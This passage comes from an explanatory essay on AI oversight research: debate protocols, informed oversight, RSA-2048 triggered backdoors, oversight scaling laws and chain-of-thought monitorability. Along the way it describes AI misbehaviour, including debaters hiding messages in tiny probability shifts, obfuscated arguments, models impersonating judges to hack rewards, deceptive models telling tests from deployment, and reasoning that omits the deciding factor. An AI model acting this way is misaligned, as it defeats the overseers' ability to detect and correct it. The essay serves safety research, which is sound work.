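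The number d is larger when small errors could change the final answer more. In the mildest case the theorems cover, d is 150, so the judge tolerates errors of up to 1/600, or about 0.17 percentage points.

A can use this tolerance to send a message. Let Q be +1 if neglect caused the damage and −1 if it didn't. A computes each probability honestly, then adds Δ × Q, where Δ is very small. Holland and colleagues prove that if Δ is below 1/(16d), here 1/2,400, the chance that A wins stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the chance that the computation itself outputs yes. Meanwhile, the information about Q in the transcript grows at least in proportion to Δ²T until it reaches its maximum.

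Suppose every step is a fair coin toss and Δ is 0.0004. A then reports 50.04% each time if Q is +1, and 49.96% if Q is −1. Nobody could detect this difference from one toss. After 6.25 million tosses, however, the expected number of 1s is 3,127,500 if Q is +1 and 3,122,500 if Q is −1, while chance typically moves the total by only about 1,250. Anyone who guessed Q from the total would be right about 98% of the time.

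The theorem measures how much information the transcript contains, whether or not the judge notices it, rather than how far a human judge's opinion would move. A person is unlikely to count millions of bits and is more likely to be swayed by the choice and order of true statements, as in the bridge example. The mathematics represents this kind of influence only loosely.

To address this, Holland and colleagues let B challenge the average error over the last W steps as well as any single report. Honest errors tend to cancel out over many steps, but a constant shift remains in the average. With this change, a debater whose shift is at least 1/(d√W) wins at most 1 time in 150, while an honest debater with a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time. A window of 278 steps would catch the shift in the coin example. However, the judge has more to check, and a debater could shift its reports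 up and down in a prearranged pattern that leaves the average error near zero.

An overseer who knew everything the debater knew would not need the window, because that knowledge would include the debater's decision to add Δ × Q. The result is therefore stronger evidence against using debate as a substitute for full knowledge than against the principle itself. But even a fully informed overseer has to judge not just the verdict but the whole exchange, including which true things the AI chose to say.

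### Situations that have not arisen yet

The discussion so far concerns outputs that the overseer can examine. In AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), Ziegler followed Christiano in splitting alignment into two problems: judging actions that are hard to evaluate and avoiding rare catastrophes. An overseer could solve the first problem and still miss a catastrophe that the model has not yet had the opportunity to cause.

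Christiano's example is a model that behaves well until it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes. Nobody has published the factors, so the trigger never appears in training. If somebody publishes them after the model is in use, the model starts to misbehave.

A model may or may not know in advance that it will misbehave when it sees a trigger. In the simplest case, it compares every input with the trigger, so a fully informed overseer would find that comparison even behind good outputs. Hubinger describes a harder case, in which a model has no wish to deceive anyone but would develop one if it thought for longer or learned more about its situation. This model contains no plan for the overseer to find, so the overseer would have to work out what the model would conclude in circumstances the model has never encountered.

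Testing can't fill this gap. Suppose a model behaves acceptably in m independent tests, and the developers then use it n times under the same conditions. If they began by treating every rate of bad behaviour as equally likely, the probability of at least one bad action in use is

n / (m + n + 1)

After a million tests without a failure, the probability of at least one failure is about 1% over the next 10,000 uses, 50% over the next million and 99% over the next 100 million. These figures assume that the model can't tell tests from real use, but a deceptive model would try to tell them apart.

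Adversarial training is a more active approach. A second AI, the adversary, searches for inputs that make the model misbehave, and training penalises the model for each one. The adversary would fail against Christiano's example even if it understood the model perfectly, because it would have to factor RSA-2048 to construct the input. Christiano's solution is to let it describe the situation instead, for example as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". The overseer then judges what the model would do there. Christiano sets two conditions for these descriptions:

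- It must be fairly easy for a model to behave acceptably in every situation that the adversary may describe.
- If there is a description under which the model would misbehave, it must be easy for the adversary to find it.

The first condition excludes descriptions such as "a situation in which the AI wants to kill everyone", which no model could pass. Hubinger would rather allow any description and weight it by how likely it is to come true. The penalty is then roughly

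P(the situation arises in use) × P(the model misbehaves, given that it arises)

If the overseer thinks the factors have a 10% chance of turning up and is 99% sure the model would then misbehave, the penalty is 0.099. The murderous description implies bad behaviour by definition, but for a well-behaved model the chance that it comes true is close to zero, so the penalty is also close to zero.

The overseer must estimate both probabilities well, and cannot test the second by running the model. Hubinger hopes that an overseer built by amplifying the model would know about every trigger the model knows about. But to estimate what will come up in deployment, the overseer needs to know how deployment differs from training, and because the overseer is built from the model, the model may learn to tell them apart.

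ARC is trying to calculate the chance of a catastrophe from the model's internal structure, without needing an example of one. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* compares ways of estimating how often a model produces some very rare output. ARC's newer work follows the rule of never assuming that unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour. ARC illustrates the rule with the numbers up to 2³⁰, or about a billion. Each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. Suppose the scores of 1,000 numbers add up to 40. A pollster would assume the remaining numbers are similar and estimate the average at 40/1,000, or 0.04. ARC starts from a mathematical argument that the +1s and −1s should balance, adjusts only for the 1,000 scores already checked, and estimates 40/2³⁰, which is almost zero.

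Sampling a model's behavior is the wrong way to estimate how often it would cause a catastrophe if the model may be behaving well only where people look. If ARC had a reliable estimate, it would train the model until the estimate was acceptably small. So far, it has good estimators for simple networks with random weights, but only partial ideas about how to handle the structure that training adds.

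### Reasons that lie in the training process

Suppose a system reasons about how to deceive its programmers. Hubinger, in *Nuances with ascription universality*, imagines recording its answer to every possible input and replacing the system with a table of those answers. The table takes the same deceptive actions without reasoning. An overseer who looked only for deceptive thinking would find none and might conclude that the table was safe.

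No real AI is simply a table, but developers often train a small model to copy a large one, and the small model can learn the large one's decisions without the reasoning behind them. For example, a large model might work out which kinds of invoice auditors never check and use them to divert money. A small model trained on its decisions might learn only that invoices of a certain kind go to a certain account. An overseer could know everything in the small model without learning why it follows this rule or, if the account looked legitimate, discovering the theft.

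Christiano replied that the table itself is not a problem, because an overseer can easily know everything it knows, but that the overseer should worry about the process that produced it. Hubinger agreed that a definition can cover this process by including the beliefs of any system that helped to create the AI. DeepMind's definition also covers it by counting factors in the training process as intrinsic reasons. In practice, however, the overseer has to understand every stage of training, which could require more than a perfect account of the finished model.

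ARC reached a similar conclusion from cryptography. Most cryptographers believe any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If a model's weights were scrambled this way, an overseer would learn nothing useful by inspecting them. ARC therefore plans to watch training and record each new structure as it forms.

The same difficulty can arise after training, when an AI works with tools, written notes and copies of itself. A harmful plan might develop over many steps, with no single step containing the whole plan. The overseer would need to treat the AI, its tools, its notes and its copies as a single AI.

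### Detecting a bad plan without a cure

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky grants that people might one day read a system's plans while it is still too weak to kill them, but argues that discovering a plan to kill them wouldn't tell them how to build a stronger system without such a plan. Even if a careful company refused to run the system, a less careful one might build its own version two years later. Yudkowsky and Soares later added, in *But some AIs partly think in English* from *If Anyone Builds It*, that warning signs don't help if nobody acts on them.

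Auditing a finished model does not in itself make the model safer. If the audit finds nothing wrong, the model would have been just as safe without it. If the audit finds a plan to kill people, the developers learn only that they need a different model. They gain more if the finding persuades other companies to stop, or if they can use it to change how they train.

Christiano's argument for universality relies on that kind of change, because the overseer's knowledge informs the scores used to train the model. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he complained that Yudkowsky objects to particular ways of using interpretability in training, when future researchers can choose better ones. He also expects developers to keep training AI systems as the systems gradually become more intelligent, so developers won't have to rely on lessons from a weak system after a sudden jump to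 a powerful one. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he said that many technical problems look hopeless but are solved after ten years of work.

Yudkowsky also raises the problem described earlier for probes, that training against a detector favours bad thoughts that are harder to detect. This problem doesn't apply to the ideal case, because the AI can't hide a thought from an overseer who knows everything it knows. But the overseer might correctly reject every output, and training might never find a system that deserves approval. Yudkowsky suspects that this will happen, since he expects capabilities to carry over to new situations much better than good goals do.

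Developers can learn more from a rejection if the overseer also has a record of training. Hubinger suggests using a trusted earlier version of the model to find when unacceptable behaviour first appeared, and then retraining from just before that point. With a million saved versions, an overseer who kept halving the range would need about 20 checks, if the behaviour persisted once it appeared. The developers would then know where to restart training, but would still have to work out what to change.

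Neither Yudkowsky nor Christiano can settle this by argument, because it depends on whether methods that work on today's models will keep working on much more powerful ones. Shah told Rob Wiblin in December 2025 that some risk remains when AI systems become able to take over, but that people can already improve oversight and interpretability by trial and error. That is a good reason to expect progress on partly understanding an AI's reasoning, but it gives less assurance about the first system that could successfully act on a bad plan.

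### The principle with its conditions

Informed oversight rules out misalignment in an AI system if all of the following hold:

1. The overseer knows all the information in the system and in the process that trained it, and draws the conclusions that matter even if the system never did.
2. The overseer judges the whole output, including what the AI chose to leave out, by a standard that deserves to be applied.
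3. The judgment covers how the system would act in the situations it will meet in use, as well as what it has just done.
4. A rejection has consequences, so that developers block the output and can train a system that earns approval.

DeepMind's short statement covers the first two conditions if "knew" and "correctly" are taken to include them. The third extends the statement's guarantee from one output to the system's future behaviour, and the fourth is needed for a correct verdict to prevent harm. Even if all four hold, an AI can still cause harm because of facts that neither it nor its overseer could have known.

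## Do honest explanations beat misleading ones?

An AI trained by debate learns to make whatever arguments win. Training makes it more honest if honest arguments usually win, but a better liar if misleading ones do. Irving and colleagues expected honest arguments to win because they thought lying was harder than refuting a lie. Theorists have since looked for debate rules that make this true, and experimenters have tested it on people and AI models, with mixed results.

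### Errors that neither side can find

The most serious problem for debate is the obfuscated argument, which contains a fatal error that neither side can locate. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes how this problem arose in debates about physics with human debaters and judges. New rules such as cross-examination defeated several other dishonest tactics, but a dishonest debater could still often produce an obfuscated argument.

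For example, let N be RSA-2048, the 617-digit number whose two prime factors were the trigger in Christiano's example. Fast tests can show that N is not prime without finding its factors, so both debaters know that it isn't. Debater A claims that it is, and argues:

1. If N were not prime, it would have a divisor between 2 and its square root.
2. That range consists of ten equal stretches.
3. None of the ten stretches contains a divisor.

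Step 3 makes ten claims, and exactly one of them is false. B knows this but can't tell which one, because finding out would amount to factoring N, which nobody is known to have done. B has to guess, and has a 1 in 10 chance of being right. A then divides the chosen stretch into ten smaller ones, and B guesses again. It takes about 308 rounds to reach a single number that the judge can test by division, so B's chance of guessing right every time is about 1 in 10³⁰⁸. B won the earlier debate about counting primes because it knew the true count for each half.

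Barnes and Christiano don't expect this particular argument to fool a careful judge, because B could explain that an error would be easy to find in its own short proof but not in A's. The physics arguments were harder to dismiss, and as far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a debater could build one for every question they were studying. The debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if its answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if its answer is wrong. It argues that the subclaim is true and supports the answer, then repeats the process with another subclaim. After enough repetitions, a debater with a wrong answer has got the judge to assume many false things, though the debater itself doesn't know which ones are false.

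Honest arguments can look like misleading ones. Some honest explanations in these debates ran to about 30 steps, with less than half of the argument written out, and a single error might have ruined them. The judge sees a long argument that one side says probably contains a mistake and the other says probably doesn't. A few random checks would probably miss a single mistake, as with the conference schedule that breaks only one of its requirements, but a judge who rejected every such argument would also reject the true ones.

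Barnes and Christiano concluded that people could trust a debate only if the argument was small enough to search for errors, or robust enough to fail only when many of its steps were wrong. This falls short of their hope of learning anything a model knows, because a model, like a human expert, may reach a correct conclusion through concepts that a layperson lacks. The argument in the layperson's terms may then be so long that the model can't find errors in it. In the complexity analogy, limiting the debaters' computing power shrinks the class of questions that debate can settle from NEXP to MA, which is roughly the questions whose answers have a proof short enough to check in full.

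### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem by requiring the debaters to write out the full argument, down to steps that a person could judge. B can then point to a false step, and a person has to judge only that step. A can't use the argument about N under these rules, because it would have to write out about 10³⁰⁸ divisions.

The guarantee is that whichever side is honest can win with little more work than it takes to solve the problem, even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments stays the same however long the argument gets, so a rater could settle a dispute over a contract of any length by reading a few sentences. If human judgments are partly random, the honest side still wins more often than not, and repeating the debate makes its victory nearly certain.

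All this assumes that an AI can produce an argument that people could check in full, and that the debaters can predict what people would say about each step. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why the first assumption may fail. A computation that is short in the AI's terms may be far too long in human terms. If the length of the human version grew with the cube of the AI's, 10,000 steps would become a trillion. An AI that writes software would have to explain how and why every piece of its code works before anyone had raised an objection. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies similar protocols with a single AI and no opponent.

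### Estimating instead of finding the error

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, let A leave most of its argument unwritten and give B an easier job. They first published the protocol in June 2025. B no longer has to find the false step and only has to say how likely each step is to be true:

1. A answers the question, and B estimates the probability that the claim is true.
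2. A breaks the claim into a few subclaims.
3. B gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. A picks a subclaim and says whether B's estimate for it is too high or too low.
5. They repeat this for the chosen subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge.

A gains in proportion to B's error if it names the right direction, and loses if it names the wrong one.

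Suppose A makes its argument about N, and for simplicity someone checks the first stretch A picks. B says that N is not prime, that exactly one of the ten claims is false, and that each has a 90% chance of being true. A can pick any stretch and say that 90% is too low. Nine times out of ten it gains 0.1, and once in ten it loses 0.9, so it gains nothing on average. To do better, A would have to know where the divisor is, so an error that neither side can find now counts against the side that made the argument.

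The new rule can also hurt an honest A. Suppose A has a correct argument with ten subclaims that must all be true. If B gives each a 95% chance and treats them as independent, B gives the conclusion only a 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, chance, although B is only 5 points too low on each subclaim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore need arguments in which small errors in the subclaims cause only a small error in the conclusion. They call a breakdown ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most probability ρε of being wrong.

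Say A claims that most of 90 studies show that a drug works, and reports that 60 of them do. The conclusion is wrong only if at least 15 of those 60 reports are wrong. If each has a 1% chance of being wrong, the average number of wrong reports is 0.6, so the chance that 15 or more are wrong is at most 0.6/15, or 4%. The breakdown therefore has ρ = 4.

| Argument | ρ | Greatest chance of a wrong conclusion if each part has a 1% chance of being wrong |
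|---|---|---|
| A majority of 90 studies, with 60 in favour | 4 | 4% |
| Ten claims that must all be true | 10 | 10% |
| A majority of 99 studies, with 50 in favour | 50 | 50% |

An honest A is guaranteed a minimum average reward against any B, however powerful, as long as A can determine whether its own subclaims are true and breaks the claim down in a stable way. For any dishonest A, there is a B that keeps A's average reward low using moderately more computing than A does. This second guarantee doesn't require stability, so unstable arguments cause the protocol to reject some truths but not to accept falsehoods. Mathematical proofs are usually unstable because one wrong line invalidates the whole proof, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving them to proof-checking software.

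The protection against a dishonest A holds only on average over many questions, so A could still win on some false ones. B's strategy also depends on A's, because the result is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which A commits to a strategy first and B responds. The proof shows that a suitable B exists, but constructs it by a procedure that needs the true answers, so developers would have to hope that training finds it. The bound on B's effort contains a factor of 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims. For ten subclaims, that factor is about a billion. The first version of the main theorem also contained an error in the definition of stability, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected in July 2026.

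### A guarantee for every question

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) removed the first two catches for the same class of problems. In its protocol, A again breaks its claim into subclaims and states the answer to each. B then either shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to small errors, in which case A loses, or chooses a subclaim to continue with. B doesn't have to know which subclaim is false, because it can choose at random.

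If A lies about the 90 studies, at least 15 of its 60 favourable reports are false, so B has at least a one-in-four chance of finding a false one by choosing among the 60 at random. For other kinds of argument, B can calculate how often to choose each subclaim so that its chance of finding a false one is at least 1 in ρ. If the debate goes five levels deep, with at least a one-in-four chance at each level, each attempt has at least a 1 in 4⁵ (1,024) chance of following the lie to the bottom. A little over 3,000 attempts give B a 95% chance of doing so at least once. An exhaustive search would check 90⁵, or about 5.9 billion, subclaims.

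Honesty is now a dominant strategy for both sides, meaning it is the best choice whatever the opponent does. The guarantee also covers each question separately. Li and colleagues expect this game to be easier to train on than one where B must keep adapting to A. An honest A still has to know the answers to its subclaims, and a person still has to judge the last subclaim correctly.

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better without new assumptions. Any protocol that treats human judgment as a black box, using only people's answers to questions, needs on the order of ρᵈ queries to find a flaw, where d is the depth of the debate. For fragile arguments, this is too many to be practical, so theorists will have to assume something about how people judge or find stable arguments for the same conclusions.

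### Learning what the judge will accept

These guarantees apply to debaters who already know how to play. In training, debaters have to learn from verdicts what will convince the judge. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, November 2026) models this learning mathematically. Questions arrive one at a time. For each, one debater proposes an answer, both debaters argue, and the judge gives a verdict. The debaters know the set of possible judges but not which one they face, and nobody ever tells them the true answer.

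Lechner and colleagues constructed problems that opposing debaters can never learn, but that cooperating debaters learn after a fixed number of mistakes. Cooperating debaters still raise objections, but they choose them to find out what the judge thinks. Lechner and colleagues also worked out the lowest limit on mistakes that a deterministic learner can guarantee in this cooperative game. The guarantee requires a judge who is always right and debaters who want the truth, and an overseer worried about misalignment can't assume that the debaters do.

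A judge's wrong verdicts can cause a learner to make many more mistakes than the judge did. For any constant d above 1, there are problems where a learner makes at most d mistakes with a perfect judge, but where k wrong verdicts cause at least on the order of d × k mistakes. If d is 20, for example, 50 wrong verdicts could lead to something like 1,000 mistakes. In ordinary learning from labels, 50 wrong labels would add about 50 mistakes plus a term that grows more slowly. The researchers constructed these problems as worst cases, so they don't predict how often real training would go wrong. They do show that an AI trained by a judge who is right 99% of the time may be right less often than the judge.

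### Experiments before 2025

Early debate experiments mostly used questions about a story that only the debaters could read. Researchers often compared debate with consultancy, in which one AI or person argues for a single answer that may be wrong. In 2022, short debates between people did not help human judges. In 2023 and 2024, longer debates did better than consultancy, first with human debaters and then with language models.

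Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's advantage weakened when judges could read the story themselves, which suggests that debaters had helped partly by finding the right passages. A 2024 DeepMind study found that in mathematics, programming and logic, where there was no hidden text, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

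Consultancy was sometimes too easy for debate to beat. A speaker in *Empirical Progress on Debate* pointed out that an AI judge in one earlier study had believed the lone consultant about 90% of the time. The follow-up, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), used a better-calibrated judge and found that training models to win debates against themselves raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points.

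### How oversight changes as models improve

Most of these studies tested only a few models, so they revealed little about what happens as the gap widens. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had many models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent. From the results they gave each model two Elo ratings per game, one as overseer and one as opponent. Elo ratings come from chess, and turn a difference in points into a chance of winning:

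P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating)/400))

An overseer rated 400 points below its opponent in a game therefore wins 1 time in 11. Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, taken from a public ranking of chatbots. They expected that as general ability increased, skill at a game would stay flat until a model could play at all, then rise in a straight line, and level off once the model played perfectly. The results for a simple counting game followed this pattern, and a straight line alone was mostly enough to fit the results for the four oversight games.

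From the fitted lines, they estimated how often oversight would succeed against a system whose general rating is 400 points above the first overseer's:

| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers must identify the one secret killer among them | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge must pick the right side after three rounds | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An auditor must spot a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
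| Wargames | A monitor must stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | 9.4% |

Debate looks far better than the rest, but a judge guessing at random would be right 50% of the time. The trends are more encouraging than the estimate. On a set of questions designed to catch common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges but no better at winning debates. In Backdoor Code, the attackers improved faster than the auditors, but stronger attackers mostly wrote more backdoors that worked, and the working ones were no harder to spot.

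The researchers told the models to deceive, and a model role-playing an escape may behave quite differently from one whose goal is to escape. They also assumed that the trends continue beyond the models they tested.

### Helping people check facts

DeepMind's fact-checking study, described earlier, tested whether people can make good use of an AI's explanation when nobody is arguing against it. Jain and colleagues ran their AI checker 50 times on each sentence and took the share of matching verdicts as its confidence. People took over when this share was 62% or less.

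In ten experiments, the researchers varied what the AI checker showed raters. Search results and quotations helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong, but showing the AI's verdict and confidence did harm when it was wrong. The display that helped most across all the sentences was not the one that helped most on sentences where the AI was unsure. As raters improved with practice, the displays that pushed them towards an answer began to make them less accurate.

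Explanations helped most when they gave people something to check and let them draw their own conclusions. The method also relies on finding cases that people judge better than the AI does. Over the full set, even a majority vote of raters was right only 80.6% of the time, well below the AI. If an AI were better than people at judging every kind of sentence, the method would have no cases to hand to people.

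### Debate as a source of reward labels

In May 2026 Elasky and colleagues tested whether a critic helps a weaker AI judge label a stronger model's answers as right or wrong, as the judge would have to do in training. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. The judge saw the whole problem and the proposed answer. In debate, it heard from the model that had proposed the answer and from a second copy of that model, which said whether it agreed and why. In consultancy, the judge heard only from the first model.

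They scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones.

| Debater and judge | Task | Problems solved alone (debater, judge) | Gain from debate over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74%, 65% | 14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68%, 59% | 1.4 points (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65%, 52% | −0.2 points (not significant) |
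| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63%, 13% | 14.0 points |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61%, 29% | 15.7 points |

Debate helped in the three pairs where the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In those pairs, the judge also treated the critic's statements as claims to check, and accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers. This is the more useful improvement in training, since each wrong answer a judge accepts teaches the model a mistake. In the other two pairs, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge checked far less once the critic had spoken, mostly summarising what the critic had said.

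Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and the pairs that benefited were also the most capable. A single critique worked as well as a longer exchange. The critic could agree and was not trained to win, so the experiment hardly tests whether honesty beats dishonesty. A reader of *When does debate help a weak judge*, a forum post about this work, called the method a scaffolded grader, and the researchers agreed that it was not adversarial.

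### Training models to win

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at DeepMind applied that pressure in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026). They trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the ordinary version, the model wrote a solution, the judge cast eight votes, and the model's reward was the share it won. In debate, the same model also played a critic that earned the remaining share. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure the results.

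Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. Its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed there, compared with a peak of 72.6% without one. Training on the true answers gave 77.3%, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between that and the no-critic peak. The lasting accuracy matters more than the extra 2 points, because developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

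When Kenton and colleagues set no limit on the length of critiques, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every debate. They think the players will end up fooling the judge unless the rules restrain them, and they limited critiques to 150 words. When the judge could not reason before answering, the critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question. The solver still became more accurate, and letting it reply to the critic made up for much of the judge's weakness.

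In this experiment, debate produced better answers but not honest explanations. That may be enough for mathematics, but amplified oversight is supposed to help the overseer understand why an AI acted, and invented quotations can't do that. A further test supports this finding. The researchers rewarded a critic for convincing the judge of the true verdict, whichever it was. The critic improved only slowly, although the same model readily learned to recognise correct solutions itself.

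Other groups got less favourable results. According to Kenton and colleagues, a similar study by Wells and colleagues in 2026 also raised accuracy, but its critic increasingly exploited the judge with false objections. Their model could already solve most of the problems, which were easier, so Wells and colleagues restricted its reasoning to leave room for improvement. *Debate with self play best of n optimization* imitates training by generating several arguments and keeping the most successful. Critiques raised accuracy in that study, but optimising the critic raised it only slightly more.

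### People and AI models as judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reports experiments with 507 people. The questions came from ten little-known topics in science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement and another for a false one, each with three turns of up to 100 words. The researchers made sure that about half of the participants started with a false belief about the general topic, and asked participants for a verdict before and after the debate.

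| Judge | Correct before | Correct after | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

Accuracy did not improve among people who heard from a single consultant (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Combining several people's verdicts after a debate, with more weight for confident ones, brought accuracy to 65.3%. Discussion among the participants did not improve accuracy beyond what the debate had achieved.

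The paper's title is a little too sweeping. Most of the AI judges already knew the answers, so debate had little to correct, and they still ended well above the human judges. When the researchers instructed AI judges to hold a true or false belief about the topic, so that they too started near 50%, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro to 60.1% and GPT-4o to 60.9%. It had no significant effect on the other three large commercial models. Instructing a judge to believe something is also a poor substitute for an actual belief, since the judge may only be following the instruction.

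The result for human judges modestly supports debate. A judge who is right 57.6% of the time would still reward the false statement in more than two out of five debates. The debaters had not been trained to win, and trained debaters might be better at defending falsehoods.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the judge lacked. A judge who hasn't read the story learns something from a quotation and can see at once that it matters. A judge who has the whole problem but can't follow the reasoning needs a debater to simplify it, which is harder than quoting the story and easier to fake. Debate also helps little when the judge already knows the answer or the critic knows no more than the judge.

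The studies also measured different things. Carro and colleagues measured whether a judge's opinion improved, Elasky and colleagues measured whether the judge's labels were accurate, and Kenton and colleagues measured whether a model trained on the judge's verdicts got better at mathematics. Kenton and colleagues' weakened judge accepted many false critiques, yet the model trained on its verdicts still improved. Conversely, a debate that helps judges today could stop helping once debaters are trained in ways that teach them to exploit those judges.

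No experiment so far reproduces the gap between a person and a much stronger AI. To score a judge, researchers need to know the right answer, so they choose questions that people or software can already settle. They then create a gap artificially. They may hide a text from the judge, but the judge understands it once it is quoted. They may use a smaller model as the judge, but it has learned from similar data to the larger one and may share its concepts and blind spots. Or they may recruit laypeople to judge questions that an expert could have judged. The dishonest debaters have mostly been following instructions or trying to score points, and none had a secret aim of its own.

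Kenton and colleagues suggest the gap may never have to be so large, because developers could use each generation of models to judge the next. In Engels and colleagues' calculation, such a chain works only if every step succeeds, so five steps that each work 90% of the time would all work only 59% of the time. The calculation treats the steps as independent, but they may not be, because a model that evaded oversight at one step would be the overseer at the next.

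## Does a model's written reasoning show why it acted?

In a debate, the judge hears only what each side decides to argue. An overseer can also read a model's chain of thought, which takes no opponent and no special tools, so it is the cheapest access anyone has to a model's reasons. How much it reveals depends on three properties:

- A text is legible if a person can read and follow it.
- It is faithful if the steps it describes match the computation that produced the answer.
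- It is monitorable if it reveals enough for someone to catch bad behaviour.

A text can have one of these without the others. Suppose the loan model from earlier refuses an applicant, and the applicant's foreign name was the deciding factor.

| What the model writes | Legible | Faithful | Reveals the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clear argument that the income is too low | Yes | No | No |
| The actual steps, name included, in a shorthand nobody can read | No | Yes | No |
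| A muddled story that gets the steps wrong but mentions the name | Yes | No | Yes |

The model might also describe its calculations accurately but leave out the name. *Lie to Me* (2026) notes in a review of earlier tests that models can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor because they omit the factor that mattered. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) therefore tracks coverage as well as legibility. Coverage means that the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer. Even full coverage isn't enough for informed oversight, because a convincing but false argument about income would also lead a reader to refuse the loan.

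### Why hard problems bring reasoning into the open

Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks that pass each piece of text through a fixed stack of layers. A model with 80 layers can do roughly 80 steps in a row before it has to output the next word. If a problem takes 1,000 steps that each depend on the one before, the model must write down at least a dozen intermediate results and read them back. The text is then part of the computation, like the carried digits in long multiplication. On an easy problem, the model can work out the answer without writing down any steps, so its written reasoning may be an explanation it made up afterwards.

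*Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) called this a lucky accident of the architecture and added that models struggled to leave things out of their reasoning even when told to. Together, these two facts suggested that a model could not carry out a complicated harmful plan without writing some of it down.

The argument has a gap, because a model may need to write out one part of its reasoning but not the part an overseer is looking for. The loan model might need to write to work out what the applicant can afford, but the name might still affect its final judgment in a step or two that needs no writing. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports monitoring failures even when the models needed the text, so after-the-fact explanation can't account for all of them. Their cause is still unknown. The behaviours were harmless stand-ins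 for dangerous ones, and the largest model had 31 billion weights, so the result doesn't show how often a leading model would omit a dangerous motive.

### Testing whether the text matches the computation

Researchers can't yet read most of a model's computation directly, so they usually test faithfulness through behaviour. One method is to change the written reasoning by cutting it short, inserting a mistake or rewording it, and then let the model finish. If the answer stays the same after every change, the model probably wasn't relying on the text.

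Another test is to ask two questions whose correct answers can't both be yes, such as whether river A is longer than river B and whether B is longer than A. If the model says yes both times and gives a sensible argument each time, at least one of the arguments did not decide the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for failures like this on standard questions, without planting anything in them. The reasoning of models trained to reason at length was more faithful than that of other models, but not entirely so.

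In Anthropic's best-known test, from 2025, researchers gave reasoning models a question with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, the model's reasoning often didn't mention it. In a smaller test that *Lie to Me* reviews, three reasoning models were much more faithful than non-reasoning models, but the test used only one set of questions and only hints that appealed to a user's opinion.

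A planted hint is a severe test because a model can take the answer from it with almost no reasoning, and so has no need to mention it in writing. Failures on such tests are therefore only weak evidence that a model could leave a plan with many steps out of its written reasoning. They matter a lot for the loan model, though, because its bias takes just as little reasoning to apply.

### From faithfulness to catching bad behaviour

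In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., July 2025), about forty researchers from rival companies and independent institutes called the ability to read models' reasoning a new and fragile opportunity. They accepted that monitoring this reasoning would miss some misbehaviour, as every known method of oversight does, and recommended using it alongside other safeguards. On this view, the text has to meet a more modest standard. It doesn't have to be a true record of the computation, as long as it often reveals bad behaviour.

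OpenAI turned this into a set of measurements in December 2025. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, had one model perform tasks while a second, the monitor, answered questions about what the first had done. They used three kinds of test:

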